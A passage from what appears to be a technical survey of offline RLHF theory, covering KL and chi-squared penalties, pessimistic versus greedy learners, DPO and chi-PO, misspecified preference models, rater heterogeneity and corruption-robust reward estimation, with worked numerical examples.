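$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree on a prompt and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for departing from the reference.

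To find the best policy under this objective, define

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r^\star(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r^\star(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r^\star = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big].$$

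The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so $\pi = \pi_\beta$ maximises the objective and is the penalised oracle.

The earlier answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2. If the reference policy gives each a third of the time, the penalised oracle with $\beta = 1$ gives A 56% of the time, B 34% and C 9%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 99.3% of the time. The unpenalised oracle always gives A. The penalised oracle never gives a response that the reference never gives, however good that response is.

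The last formula also shows that the penalised gap of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ equals $\beta$ times its average divergence from $\pi_\beta$. With a fixed penalty, the learned policy must therefore converge to $\pi_\beta$ as the gap vanishes, whereas without a penalty the gap can vanish while the learner keeps switching between tied responses. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the penalised gap is 0.001, the average divergence is 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies then differ in the probability of any set of responses by at most about 7 percentage points on average.

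### How much true reward the penalty gives up

The penalised oracle scores at least as well as the unpenalised oracle $\pi^\star$ on $J_\beta$. Rearranging that inequality gives

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_\beta) \;\le\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

If the reference gives the best response to each prompt with probability 0.01, the divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty therefore lowers the true reward by at most 0.46.

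The actual loss depends on how much worse the other responses are. If they are all worse by 1, the penalised oracle gives the best response 99.6% of the time and loses 0.0045. The loss is largest when they are all worse by about 0.36. The penalised oracle then gives the best response 27% of the time and loses 0.26.

The bound can be large for long texts. A 200-word answer may have a reference probability of $e^{-100}$, which would make the bound 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. But the same argument works with any comparison policy. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are within 0.05 of the best. A policy that samples only from that 1% has a divergence of 4.6 from the reference, so the penalised oracle loses at most $0.05 + 0.46$.

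With $\beta$ fixed, more comparisons do not reduce this loss. The ordinary gap and the penalised gap are related by

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Fast convergence concerns the term in brackets.

### The penalty supplies coverage

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z$ lie between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. Their ratio therefore satisfies

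$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

With $R = 1$, the penalised oracle gives any response at most about 2.7 times as often as the reference does if $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often if $\beta = 0.1$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this bound. The bound holds for the optimum under any reward function in the range, including a wrong one.

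If the reference model also generated the responses that raters compared, every policy the learner might choose has a coverage coefficient of at most $e^{R/\beta}$, so the penalty provides a form of all-policy coverage. Without the penalty there is no such limit, because the learner can pick a response that the reference model generates once in a billion samples.

The penalised oracle's coverage is often much better than this limit. If the reference gives a best response with probability 0.01, the oracle gives no response more than 100 times as often as the reference, whatever $\beta$ is. For a policy fitted to wrong rewards, the largest such ratio may be much closer to $e^{R/\beta}$, because the policy may favour a response that the reference almost never gives.

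### Why the penalised gap can shrink as 1/n

Xiong and colleagues combined pessimism with the penalty for linear rewards and Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their bound has the same form as the unpenalised one, about $2R_n\,w(\pi_\beta)$, and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the data covers the penalised oracle. The learner can subtract uncertainty from the policy's average value or from each response's reward, as in the unpenalised case. The second is easier to combine with standard training software.

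Their bound is proportional to the error in the estimated rewards. Near the penalised oracle, though, the loss is proportional to the square of that error. Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by $d$, and the learner estimates the difference as $-d$. Without a penalty, a greedy learner picks the worse response and loses $d$. With a penalty, its loss is

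$$d\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{d}{2\beta}\Big) \approx \frac{d^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{when } d \text{ is small compared with } \beta.$$

| True difference $d$ | Loss without a penalty | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0012 |

With $\beta = 1$, an error one-tenth as large causes a loss one-hundredth as large. The penalised objective is smooth and curves downwards around its maximum, so a small step away from the best policy reduces the objective very little. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another. Estimation errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so a loss proportional to their square shrinks as $1/n$. The last column shows that this advantage disappears when the error is large compared with $\beta$.

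Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use a general version of this fact. Let $g$ be any estimate of the reward, and let $\pi_g$ be the best penalised policy under $g$. Then

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_g) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_{\text{mid}}}\big[(g - r^\star)^2\big],$$

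where $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ is the best penalised policy under some reward function between $g$ and $r^\star$. On responses like those in the dataset, the squared error shrinks as $1/n$. The difficulty is that $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ depends on the estimate and may favour responses with little data.

Zhao and colleagues remove this dependence with pessimism. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's estimated reward so that, with high probability, $g$ never exceeds $r^\star$. Replacing $r^\star$ with $g$ then lowers the reward most for the responses with the largest errors, which moves probability away from them. The average squared error under $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ is therefore no larger than under $\pi_\beta$, so the data only needs to cover the penalised oracle. The number of observations needed to reach a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, multiplied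 by a coverage coefficient and the complexity of the reward class. Earlier analyses required either all-policy coverage or on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. The main proof is for numerical rewards, and the paper extends it to Bradley-Terry comparisons.

Wu and colleagues leave the estimate alone. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the best penalised policy under it, a method they call greedy sampling. The density-ratio bound limits how far $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ can be from the reference, so a small error on the reference's responses implies a small error under $\pi_{\text{mid}}$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of $N$ candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the penalised gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

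$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data covers pairs of responses from the reference policy. It equals 1 if the compared pairs have the same distribution as independent pairs from the reference. Greedy sampling needs no confidence set, which saves a lot of computation.

### When the faster rate begins

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determined how the best possible rate depends on $\beta$ for numerical rewards with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses per prompt. Let $C^\star$ be the largest ratio between the penalised oracle's probability of a response and the reference's. Apart from logarithmic factors, the pessimistic learner's penalised gap is at most of order

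$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC^\star}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^\star}{n}}\right\},$$

and no method can improve on this in the worst case.

The two expressions are equal at $n = SAC^\star/\beta^2$, where both equal $\beta$, so the $1/n$ rate begins only once the bound has fallen to about $\beta$. For example, if $SAC^\star = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then ignoring constants, the bound falls at the square-root rate until $n = 100{,}000$, where it is 0.1. At $n = 10$ million it is 0.001, compared with 0.01 at the square-root rate.

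The number of responses multiplies the penalised bound, but it appeared only inside a logarithm in the earlier bound for a pessimistic choice among actions. This is because the penalised oracle gives many responses some probability, so the learner has to estimate many rewards accurately. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalised oracle divides its probability among all the tied best responses in the same proportions as the reference. Without a penalty, the learner only has to find one of them.

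### Is pessimism unnecessary, or does the penalty hide its cost?

The greedy result can be read in two ways. A learner with a KL penalty may not need pessimism, or the penalty may already serve the same purpose as pessimism, but with worse constants in the bound. Setting $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, a target gap of 0.01 and a million candidate reward functions in the bound of Wu and colleagues gives these figures.

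| $\beta$ | Comparisons sufficient for greedy sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 130 trillion |

The pessimistic bound contains only $1/\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by ten if the coverage coefficient stays the same. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

A small example suggests that some exponential dependence is unavoidable for a plain estimate. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, and the reference almost always gives a common answer with reward 0.5. Once in 22,000 times it gives a rare answer with reward 0. A dataset of 5,000 comparisons probably doesn't include the rare answer, so a reward function that assigns it a reward of 1 fits the votes perfectly. If the fitting routine returns that function, the rare answer's weight relative to the common one is

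$$\frac{1}{22{,}000}\,e^{(1-0.5)/0.05} = \frac{e^{10}}{22{,}000} \approx 1.$$

The greedy policy then gives the rare, bad answer half the time. A pessimistic learner uses that answer's worst plausible reward, 0, and almost never gives it. The penalised oracle almost always gives the common answer, so the data covers the oracle very well. In general, an answer rare enough to be missing from the data can cause the greedy policy to make this mistake until the number of comparisons reaches the order of $e^{1/(2\beta)}$.

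With $\beta = 1$, the rare answer's relative weight would be less than 0.0001, and the same error in the reward would hardly matter. So the first reading is reasonable when $\beta$ is comparable to the range of rewards. When $\beta$ is much smaller, the second reading is more accurate, because the coverage the penalty guarantees is too weak to be useful at realistic dataset sizes.

Wu and colleagues' experiments do not test that second case. They use $\beta = 1$, six possible actions and a learner that keeps collecting comparisons. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative losses than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

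### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

If a developer wants the highest true reward and uses the penalty only to guard against errors in the learned reward, the relevant gap is the ordinary one. For that gap to vanish, $\beta$ has to shrink as data accumulates, or the loss from the penalty will remain.

With pessimism, the bound on the penalised gap is proportional to $1/(\beta n)$ if coverage stays bounded. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ makes both this term and the loss from the penalty shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for true reward. The greedy bound contains $e^{2/\beta}/n$, which is small only if $\beta$ stays above about $2/\log n$, a threshold of 0.14 for a million comparisons and 0.07 for a trillion. The greedy guarantee for true reward therefore improves only as $1/\log n$.

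Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this weakness is real and not just a loose bound. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the penalised oracle in reverse. Since $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly:

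$$P(a^1 \text{ preferred to } a^0) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^0\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^0\mid s)}\right).$$

If the candidate policies correspond exactly to the candidate reward functions, DPO returns the same policy as greedy sampling.

The example has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a decent response, with reward 0.5, half the time and a poor one, with reward 0, almost all the rest of the time. It gives each of the other two responses with probability $1/(2n)$. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. In about 14% of datasets neither appears, so the learner may swap their rewards. No method can then reliably find the best response, but a good method should still do about as well as the decent response.

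The table gives the loss in true reward relative to the decent response when $n = 10{,}000$ and the learner has made this mistake. The last column is for $\chi^2$-preference optimization ($\chi$PO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

| $\beta$ | Loss with DPO | Loss with $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss in this example stays above a constant whenever $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.054 here. Setting $\beta$ to 0.11 prevents the failure on this prompt but lowers reward on others. If two equally common responses differ by 0.1 in reward, a policy with that KL penalty gives the worse one 29% of the time, even when it is computed from the exact rewards. With a more elaborate construction, Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every value of $\beta$.

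This is compatible with the greedy result. Wu and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed and compare the learned policy with the penalised oracle, which also stays near the reference. With $\beta$ fixed, a large enough dataset rules out the mistake. Huang and colleagues compare policies by true reward, so $\beta$ needs to shrink as $n$ grows, which makes the mistake possible again.

### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

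$\chi$PO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it uses $z + \log z$. This corresponds to adding a second penalty, $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$-divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(C^\pi - 1), \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[z].$$

The quantity $C^\pi$ is a coverage coefficient, so the learner pays directly for poor coverage. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the typical error in estimated reward differences between responses from the reference. For another policy $\pi$, the error can be about $\epsilon_n\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ limits the possible overestimate, because

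$$\epsilon_n\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_n^2}{4\beta}$$

for every value of $C^\pi$. A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio and cannot keep up with the square root.

For instance, let $\epsilon_n = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.01$, and consider a policy that always gives one response, which has probability 1/10,000 under the reference policy. Its estimated reward could be too high by about 1. The KL penalty is 0.09, which is too small to offset that error, while the $\chi^2$ penalty is about 50. The $\chi^2$ penalty also limits the density ratio more tightly. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 22,000 under a KL penalty and roughly $1 + R/\beta = 11$ under a $\chi^2$ penalty.

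Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants, $\chi$PO falls short of any comparison policy $\pi$ in true reward by at most

$$\epsilon_n\sqrt{C^\pi} + \beta\,C^\pi + \frac{\epsilon_n^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = \epsilon_n/\sqrt{C^\pi}$ makes all three terms equal, and the total shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with single-policy coverage. This assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The error $\epsilon_n$ still includes a factor from the Bradley-Terry model that is exponential in the reward range, but no factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of an unknown policy, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from the data. Setting $\beta = \epsilon_n$ avoids this problem but replaces $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ with $C^\pi$ in the bound.

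The goal can also include a $\chi^2$ penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that a greedy learner then reaches a penalised gap of $\varepsilon$ without pessimism or any coverage condition, using a number of observations that is roughly the complexity of the reward class divided by $\beta\varepsilon$. In their simulations, poorer coverage increased the gap under a KL penalty but made little difference under a $\chi^2$ penalty once the dataset was large.

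The coverage condition disappears because the new oracle stays much closer to the reference. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference gives a good response, with reward 1, only 1% of the time and otherwise gives responses with reward 0. The oracle under the KL penalty gives the good response 99.6% of the time. The oracle under the $\chi^2$ penalty gives it 11% of the time, so a learner that matches this oracle still gets a true reward 0.89 below the maximum.

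Another common penalty reverses the KL divergence, averaging over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ observations are enough with this penalty too. When the penalty is weak, $1/\varepsilon^2$ are needed again, as with the usual KL penalty.

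## Errors that more comparisons do not remove

The guarantees so far assume that the learner's reward class contains the true reward and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. If either assumption is false, more comparisons remove the sampling error but leave an error that does not depend on the dataset's size. The pessimistic penalty covers only sampling error, so it shrinks to zero while the other error remains.

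### What the estimate converges to

For a pair with feature difference $x$, let $p(x)$ be the actual probability that a rater picks $a^1$. As the dataset grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, so the estimate approaches

$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[p(x)\log\sigma(\theta^\top x) + (1-p(x))\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big)\Big].$$

If the model is right, $\theta^\dagger$ is the true weight vector. Otherwise, it is the wrong reward whose predicted votes are closest to the real ones on average over the pairs in the data. In that case, the confidence set shrinks around $\theta^\dagger$ and eventually excludes the true reward. The proof for pessimism then fails because it requires that the learner never overestimate the value of the policy it chose.

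Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer with true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The learner assumes that reward is $\theta$ times length, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. If 80% of comparisons are short against medium and 20% are medium against long, the longer answer wins $0.8\times0.731 + 0.2\times0.269 = 63.9\%$ of comparisons, and the estimate of $\theta$ converges to 0.57. Greedy and pessimistic learners both eventually pick the long answer, leaving a gap of 1. If the proportions are reversed, $\theta$ converges to −0.57 and both learners pick the short answer, again leaving a gap of 1.

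The data covers all three answers in both cases. Changing the mix of pairs changes the value the estimate converges to because the model is wrong; under a correct model, it would only change how fast the estimate converges.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model also fails when raters want different things. Suppose 30% of raters prefer response $x$ to response $y$ by 4 units of reward, and 70% prefer $y$ by 1. The mean reward favours $x$ by $0.3\times4 - 0.7\times1 = 0.5$. But the share of votes for $x$ is

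$$0.3\,\sigma(4) + 0.7\,\sigma(-1) = 0.295 + 0.188 = 48.3\%.$$

The minority's strong preference for $x$ has little effect on the fit, because a rater who already picks $x$ 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often. In a single Bradley-Terry fit, the estimated reward of $x$ minus that of $y$ converges to −0.07, so the learner ends up choosing $y$ and losing 0.5 however many comparisons it gets. More comparisons make the greedy learner worse on average, because they make it less likely to choose $x$ through sampling error.

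| Votes | Chance that the greedy learner picks $x$ | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 1,001 | 14% | 0.43 |
| 10,001 | 0.03% | 0.50 |

A pessimistic learner that allows two standard errors has an interval of about $-0.07 \pm 4/\sqrt n$. On average, this interval stops containing the true difference of 0.5 after about 50 votes. If $x$ is the reference, pessimism protects the learner only until the interval excludes zero, typically at about 3,400 votes, when the learner switches from $x$ to $y$.

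No other method could do better with the same anonymous votes, because a population in which everyone prefers $y$ by 0.07 would also produce the 48.3%, and in that population $y$ is the better response.

So far, the oracle has been the policy with the highest mean reward. This definition assumes that a unit of reward counts equally for every rater, which the votes do not establish. A rater who picks $x$ 98% of the time may care a great deal about the difference, or may care a little and choose very consistently.

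If the oracle instead follows the majority of raters, it picks $y$ and the Bradley-Terry fit has no gap. That agreement is not guaranteed either. If 40% of raters preferred $x$ by 4 and 60% preferred $y$ by 0.5, $x$ would win 62% of the votes although most raters prefer $y$. With two responses, a pooled fit gives the higher score to the one with more votes, which can differ from the one most raters prefer and from the one with the higher mean reward.

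In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as a question to settle before estimation. The target could be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or a robust aggregate. A policy's gap to the oracle can vanish under one of these targets and remain large under another.

A learner that knows which group each vote came from can fit the two differences separately and average them. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of that average is about 0.14, small enough to show that $x$ has the higher mean reward.

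### Raters who differ in reliability

Raters may also share the same values but differ in how carefully they judge. Suppose C is 2 units better than B, and A is 1 unit better than B. Careful raters, whose choices reflect twice the true difference, compare A with B. Careless raters, whose choices reflect half the true difference, compare C with B. A reward model fitted to all the votes as if raters were equally careful places A 2 units above B and C only 1 unit above B. The learner therefore picks A and loses 1 unit, no matter how many votes are collected.

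Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability that depends on known traits $u$, such as age, education and experience with language models:

$$P(a^1 \text{ preferred to } a^0) = \sigma\Big(m_\gamma(u)\,\big[r_\theta(s,a^1) - r_\theta(s,a^0)\big]\Big).$$

The reward $r_\theta$ is linear and the same for all raters. The multiplier $m_\gamma(u)$ is large for consistent raters, zero for those who choose at random, and negative for those who tend to pick the worse answer. In the example, the model could correct the mistake once both groups had compared some of the same answers.

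The likelihood is easy to maximise over the reward weights or the reliability weights alone but not over both together, so the algorithm alternates between small steps on each. If it starts close enough to the true values, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

The estimates are also approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence interval for the reward of any response:

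$$r_{\hat\theta}(s,a) \;\pm\; q\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top \hat S\,\phi(s,a)}{n}}.$$

Here $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and $\hat S$ estimates the variance of the reward weights, including the uncertainty from not knowing the raters' reliability. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92–94% of the time with 200 or 400 comparisons, and about 95% with 600.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and found, for instance, that raters aged 55–64 were more reliable than the baseline group. The intervals could be wide. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18.

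Their pessimistic best-of-N rule uses these intervals to choose among $N$ candidate answers from a language model. Ordinary best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward, while the pessimistic version picks the one with the highest lower bound. With high probability, its gap to the best of the $N$ candidates is at most

$$\frac{3q}{\sqrt n}\,\Big\|\tilde I^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(s,a_\star(s))\big]\Big\|_2,$$

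where $a_\star(s)$ is the best candidate and $\tilde I$ measures how much information each comparison gives about the reward weights. The gap therefore vanishes again, at the usual rate.

The gap vanishes again because the model now describes the raters correctly, which removes the permanent error, and not because of pessimism. The bound depends only on how well the data covers the best candidates, but the theorem also assumes that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. That is all-policy coverage, under which the ordinary best-of-N rule would converge too.

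The model also cannot resolve real disagreement between raters. In the example with $x$ and $y$, it could fit both groups' votes perfectly by giving one group a positive multiplier and the other a negative one. If the 30% group is the baseline, with a multiplier of 1, then $x$ is better by 4 and the other raters have a multiplier of −1/4. If the 70% group is the baseline, then $y$ is better by 1 and the other raters have a multiplier of −4. Both versions fit the votes equally well, so whether $x$ or $y$ is ranked higher depends on which group is chosen as the baseline.

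### Preferences without a reward function

Some patterns of votes do not fit any reward function. Suppose response A beats response B in 55% of votes and response C in 55%, while B beats C in 95%. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins and gives B a reward 0.44 higher than A's. It therefore predicts that B beats A in 61% of votes, but B wins only 45%.

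Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the reward function. The learner instead estimates $P(s,a,a')$, the probability that raters prefer $a$ to $a'$, which may contain cycles. Without a reward there is no highest-scoring policy, so the comparator comes from a game between two policies:

$$J(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\big[P(s,a,a')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

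with $a$ drawn from $\pi$ and $a'$ from $\pi'$. The Nash policy $\pi_N$ does best against its strongest opponent, and in this game it is unique. By symmetry its value is one half. The gap of a learned policy is $\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} J(\hat\pi,\pi')$. When $\beta$ is negligible, a gap of 0.02 means that no other policy beats the learned one in more than 52% of votes. In the example with A, B and C, the Nash policy then always gives A.

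Their pessimistic algorithm resembles FREEHAND, but its confidence set contains preference functions instead of rewards, and it takes the worst case over all opponents as well. With $K$ candidate functions, the gap is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all opponents $\pi'$, of the squared error in predicting how $\pi_N$ performs against $\pi'$ to the average squared error on the data. The data must therefore cover the Nash policy $\pi_N$ against every opponent, a condition called unilateral coverage.

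Covering the Nash policy alone is not enough. Suppose raters compare only A with B, and each wins half the time. In one possible world, A beats C 70% of the time and B always loses to C. In the other, A and B swap roles. The Nash policy is always A in the first world and always B in the second, so the data covers it in both. But a learner that picks A or B may always lose to C, and the best mixture of all three responses guarantees only 41% of votes. Every method therefore has a gap of at least 0.086 in one of the two worlds. With a reward function, a pessimistic learner could ignore C by not choosing it, but in the game C still matters because an opponent can choose it.

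*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result of Huang and colleagues that single-policy coverage is not enough under general preferences. Ye and colleagues doubt that language-model datasets meet the stronger coverage condition needed instead. They cite reports of trained policies giving responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as often as the initial model. This is one reason they also study learners that can collect new comparisons.

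The more general model can still predict votes better. When Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from LLaMA3-8B on the same data, the general model was correct on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model on 87.8%. In three other categories, their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The result supports judging two answers together, but does not show that raters' preferences are circular.

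### Corrupted votes

Even if the vote model is right for honest raters, it can fail when some of the votes are false. In the version of the four-action example where 5% of comparisons are between $a_2$ and $a_3$, both learners normally find $a_4$. An attacker who controls a share $\alpha = 2\%$ of all votes can use them on that rare pair to raise $a_2$'s share from 27% to 67%. The estimate of $\theta_1$ then converges to 0.70 instead of −1, and both learners pick $a_1$ and lose 1.0 for all sufficiently large datasets.

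The earlier proof for the estimation error shows how much harm is possible. With $\Delta$ as the error in the weights, the corrupted votes add at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}} |x_i^\top\Delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\alpha}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$$

to the right-hand side, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error bound therefore gains a term of order $\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$, which does not contain $n$.

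*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for this problem. The attacker may change trajectories as well as votes. The learner estimates the reward by looking for weights that maximize the likelihood of the best-fitting share $1-\alpha$ of the comparisons, ignoring the rest. It then plans pessimistically over a confidence set. Most of the paper's bounds have the form $g(\alpha) + c/\sqrt n$, and only the second term shrinks with more data.

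*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves the remaining term for single responses when the attacker can change only votes. It also reports that an error in the earlier proof had hidden a factor of $1/\gamma$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several interacting agents, each with its own preferences.

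| Work | What the data covers | Term that remains as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Every feature direction | nearly $\alpha$ |
| Mandal and colleagues | The target policy | $\alpha^{1/4}$, or $\alpha^{1/2}$ with a further coverage condition |
| Zhou and colleagues | Every feature direction | $\alpha$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | The target policy | $\alpha^{1/2}$ |
| Nika and colleagues | Every feature direction | nearly $\alpha$ |
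| Nika and colleagues | An equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it | $\alpha^{1/2}$ |

With 1% corruption ($\alpha = 0.01$), $\alpha^{1/4}$ is 0.32 and $\alpha^{1/2}$ is 0.1, before factors for coverage, features and trajectory length. *SquareχPO* replaces the log-likelihood in χPO with a squared error, which limits the effect of any one false label. Its bound covers general policy classes but still contains $\sqrt\alpha$.

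Better methods may lower these upper bounds, but no method can eliminate the permanent error. If 5% of votes are false, they can turn a true difference of 0.1 between two responses into an even split, whichever response is better. No method can then identify the better response, so every method has an expected gap of at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

Random errors at a known rate are much less harmful. If 10% of votes flip at random, a true share of 52.5% becomes 52%, and the learner can recover it by dividing the excess over one half by 0.8. This correction makes the estimate noisier, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as many votes, but the gap still vanishes. Flipping votes deliberately in this way also protects raters' privacy. If an attacker alters votes after the flipping, the correction magnifies the effect of false and honest votes alike by a factor of 1.25, and in the analysis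 by Zhou and colleagues the permanent term grows by the same factor.

### Richer models and wider confidence sets

A richer reward class removes the error if the original class could not represent the true rewards. In the example with three answer lengths, adding squared length as a feature lets the learner represent them exactly. A class that is too small may also be detectable from the votes. In the example where A beat B and B beat C, a Bradley-Terry model that matched those two results would predict that A beats C in 96% of votes, but the actual figure was 55%.

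But a richer class has more parameters to estimate and needs broader coverage. For ten responses to a prompt, a reward model has nine independent reward differences, while a general preference model has 45 separate probabilities. No reward class can recover the mean reward in the example with $x$ and $y$ unless the data includes information about the voters.

The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes a doubly robust method that estimates both the preferences and the reference policy. It remains consistent if either model is correct, but this guarantee does not hold if both are wrong.

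Another remedy is to stop the confidence set from shrinking below a minimum size. If the true weights lie within distance $b$ of the limit $\theta^\dagger$ in the data-weighted norm, a learner can use a radius of $R_n + b$. The usual proof then gives

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,(R_n + b)\,w(\pi^\star) \;\longrightarrow\; 2b\,w(\pi^\star),$$

provided the width stays constant.

The corruption-robust methods build in such a floor. Mandal and colleagues keep every reward whose average log-likelihood per comparison is within

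$$6\alpha H\sqrt d + \frac{2d}{n}\log\frac{Hn}{\delta}$$

of their estimate's. Only the second term shrinks. Nika and colleagues use a radius that depends on the corruption level and coverage but not on the size of the dataset, when the data covers every feature direction.

In the four-action example, the attack leaves the true weights 0.38 from the estimate, so a floor of 0.4 keeps them in the set. The table shows the gap for large datasets.

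| Confidence set | No attack | 2% of votes corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to a point | 0 | 1.0 |
| Floor of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

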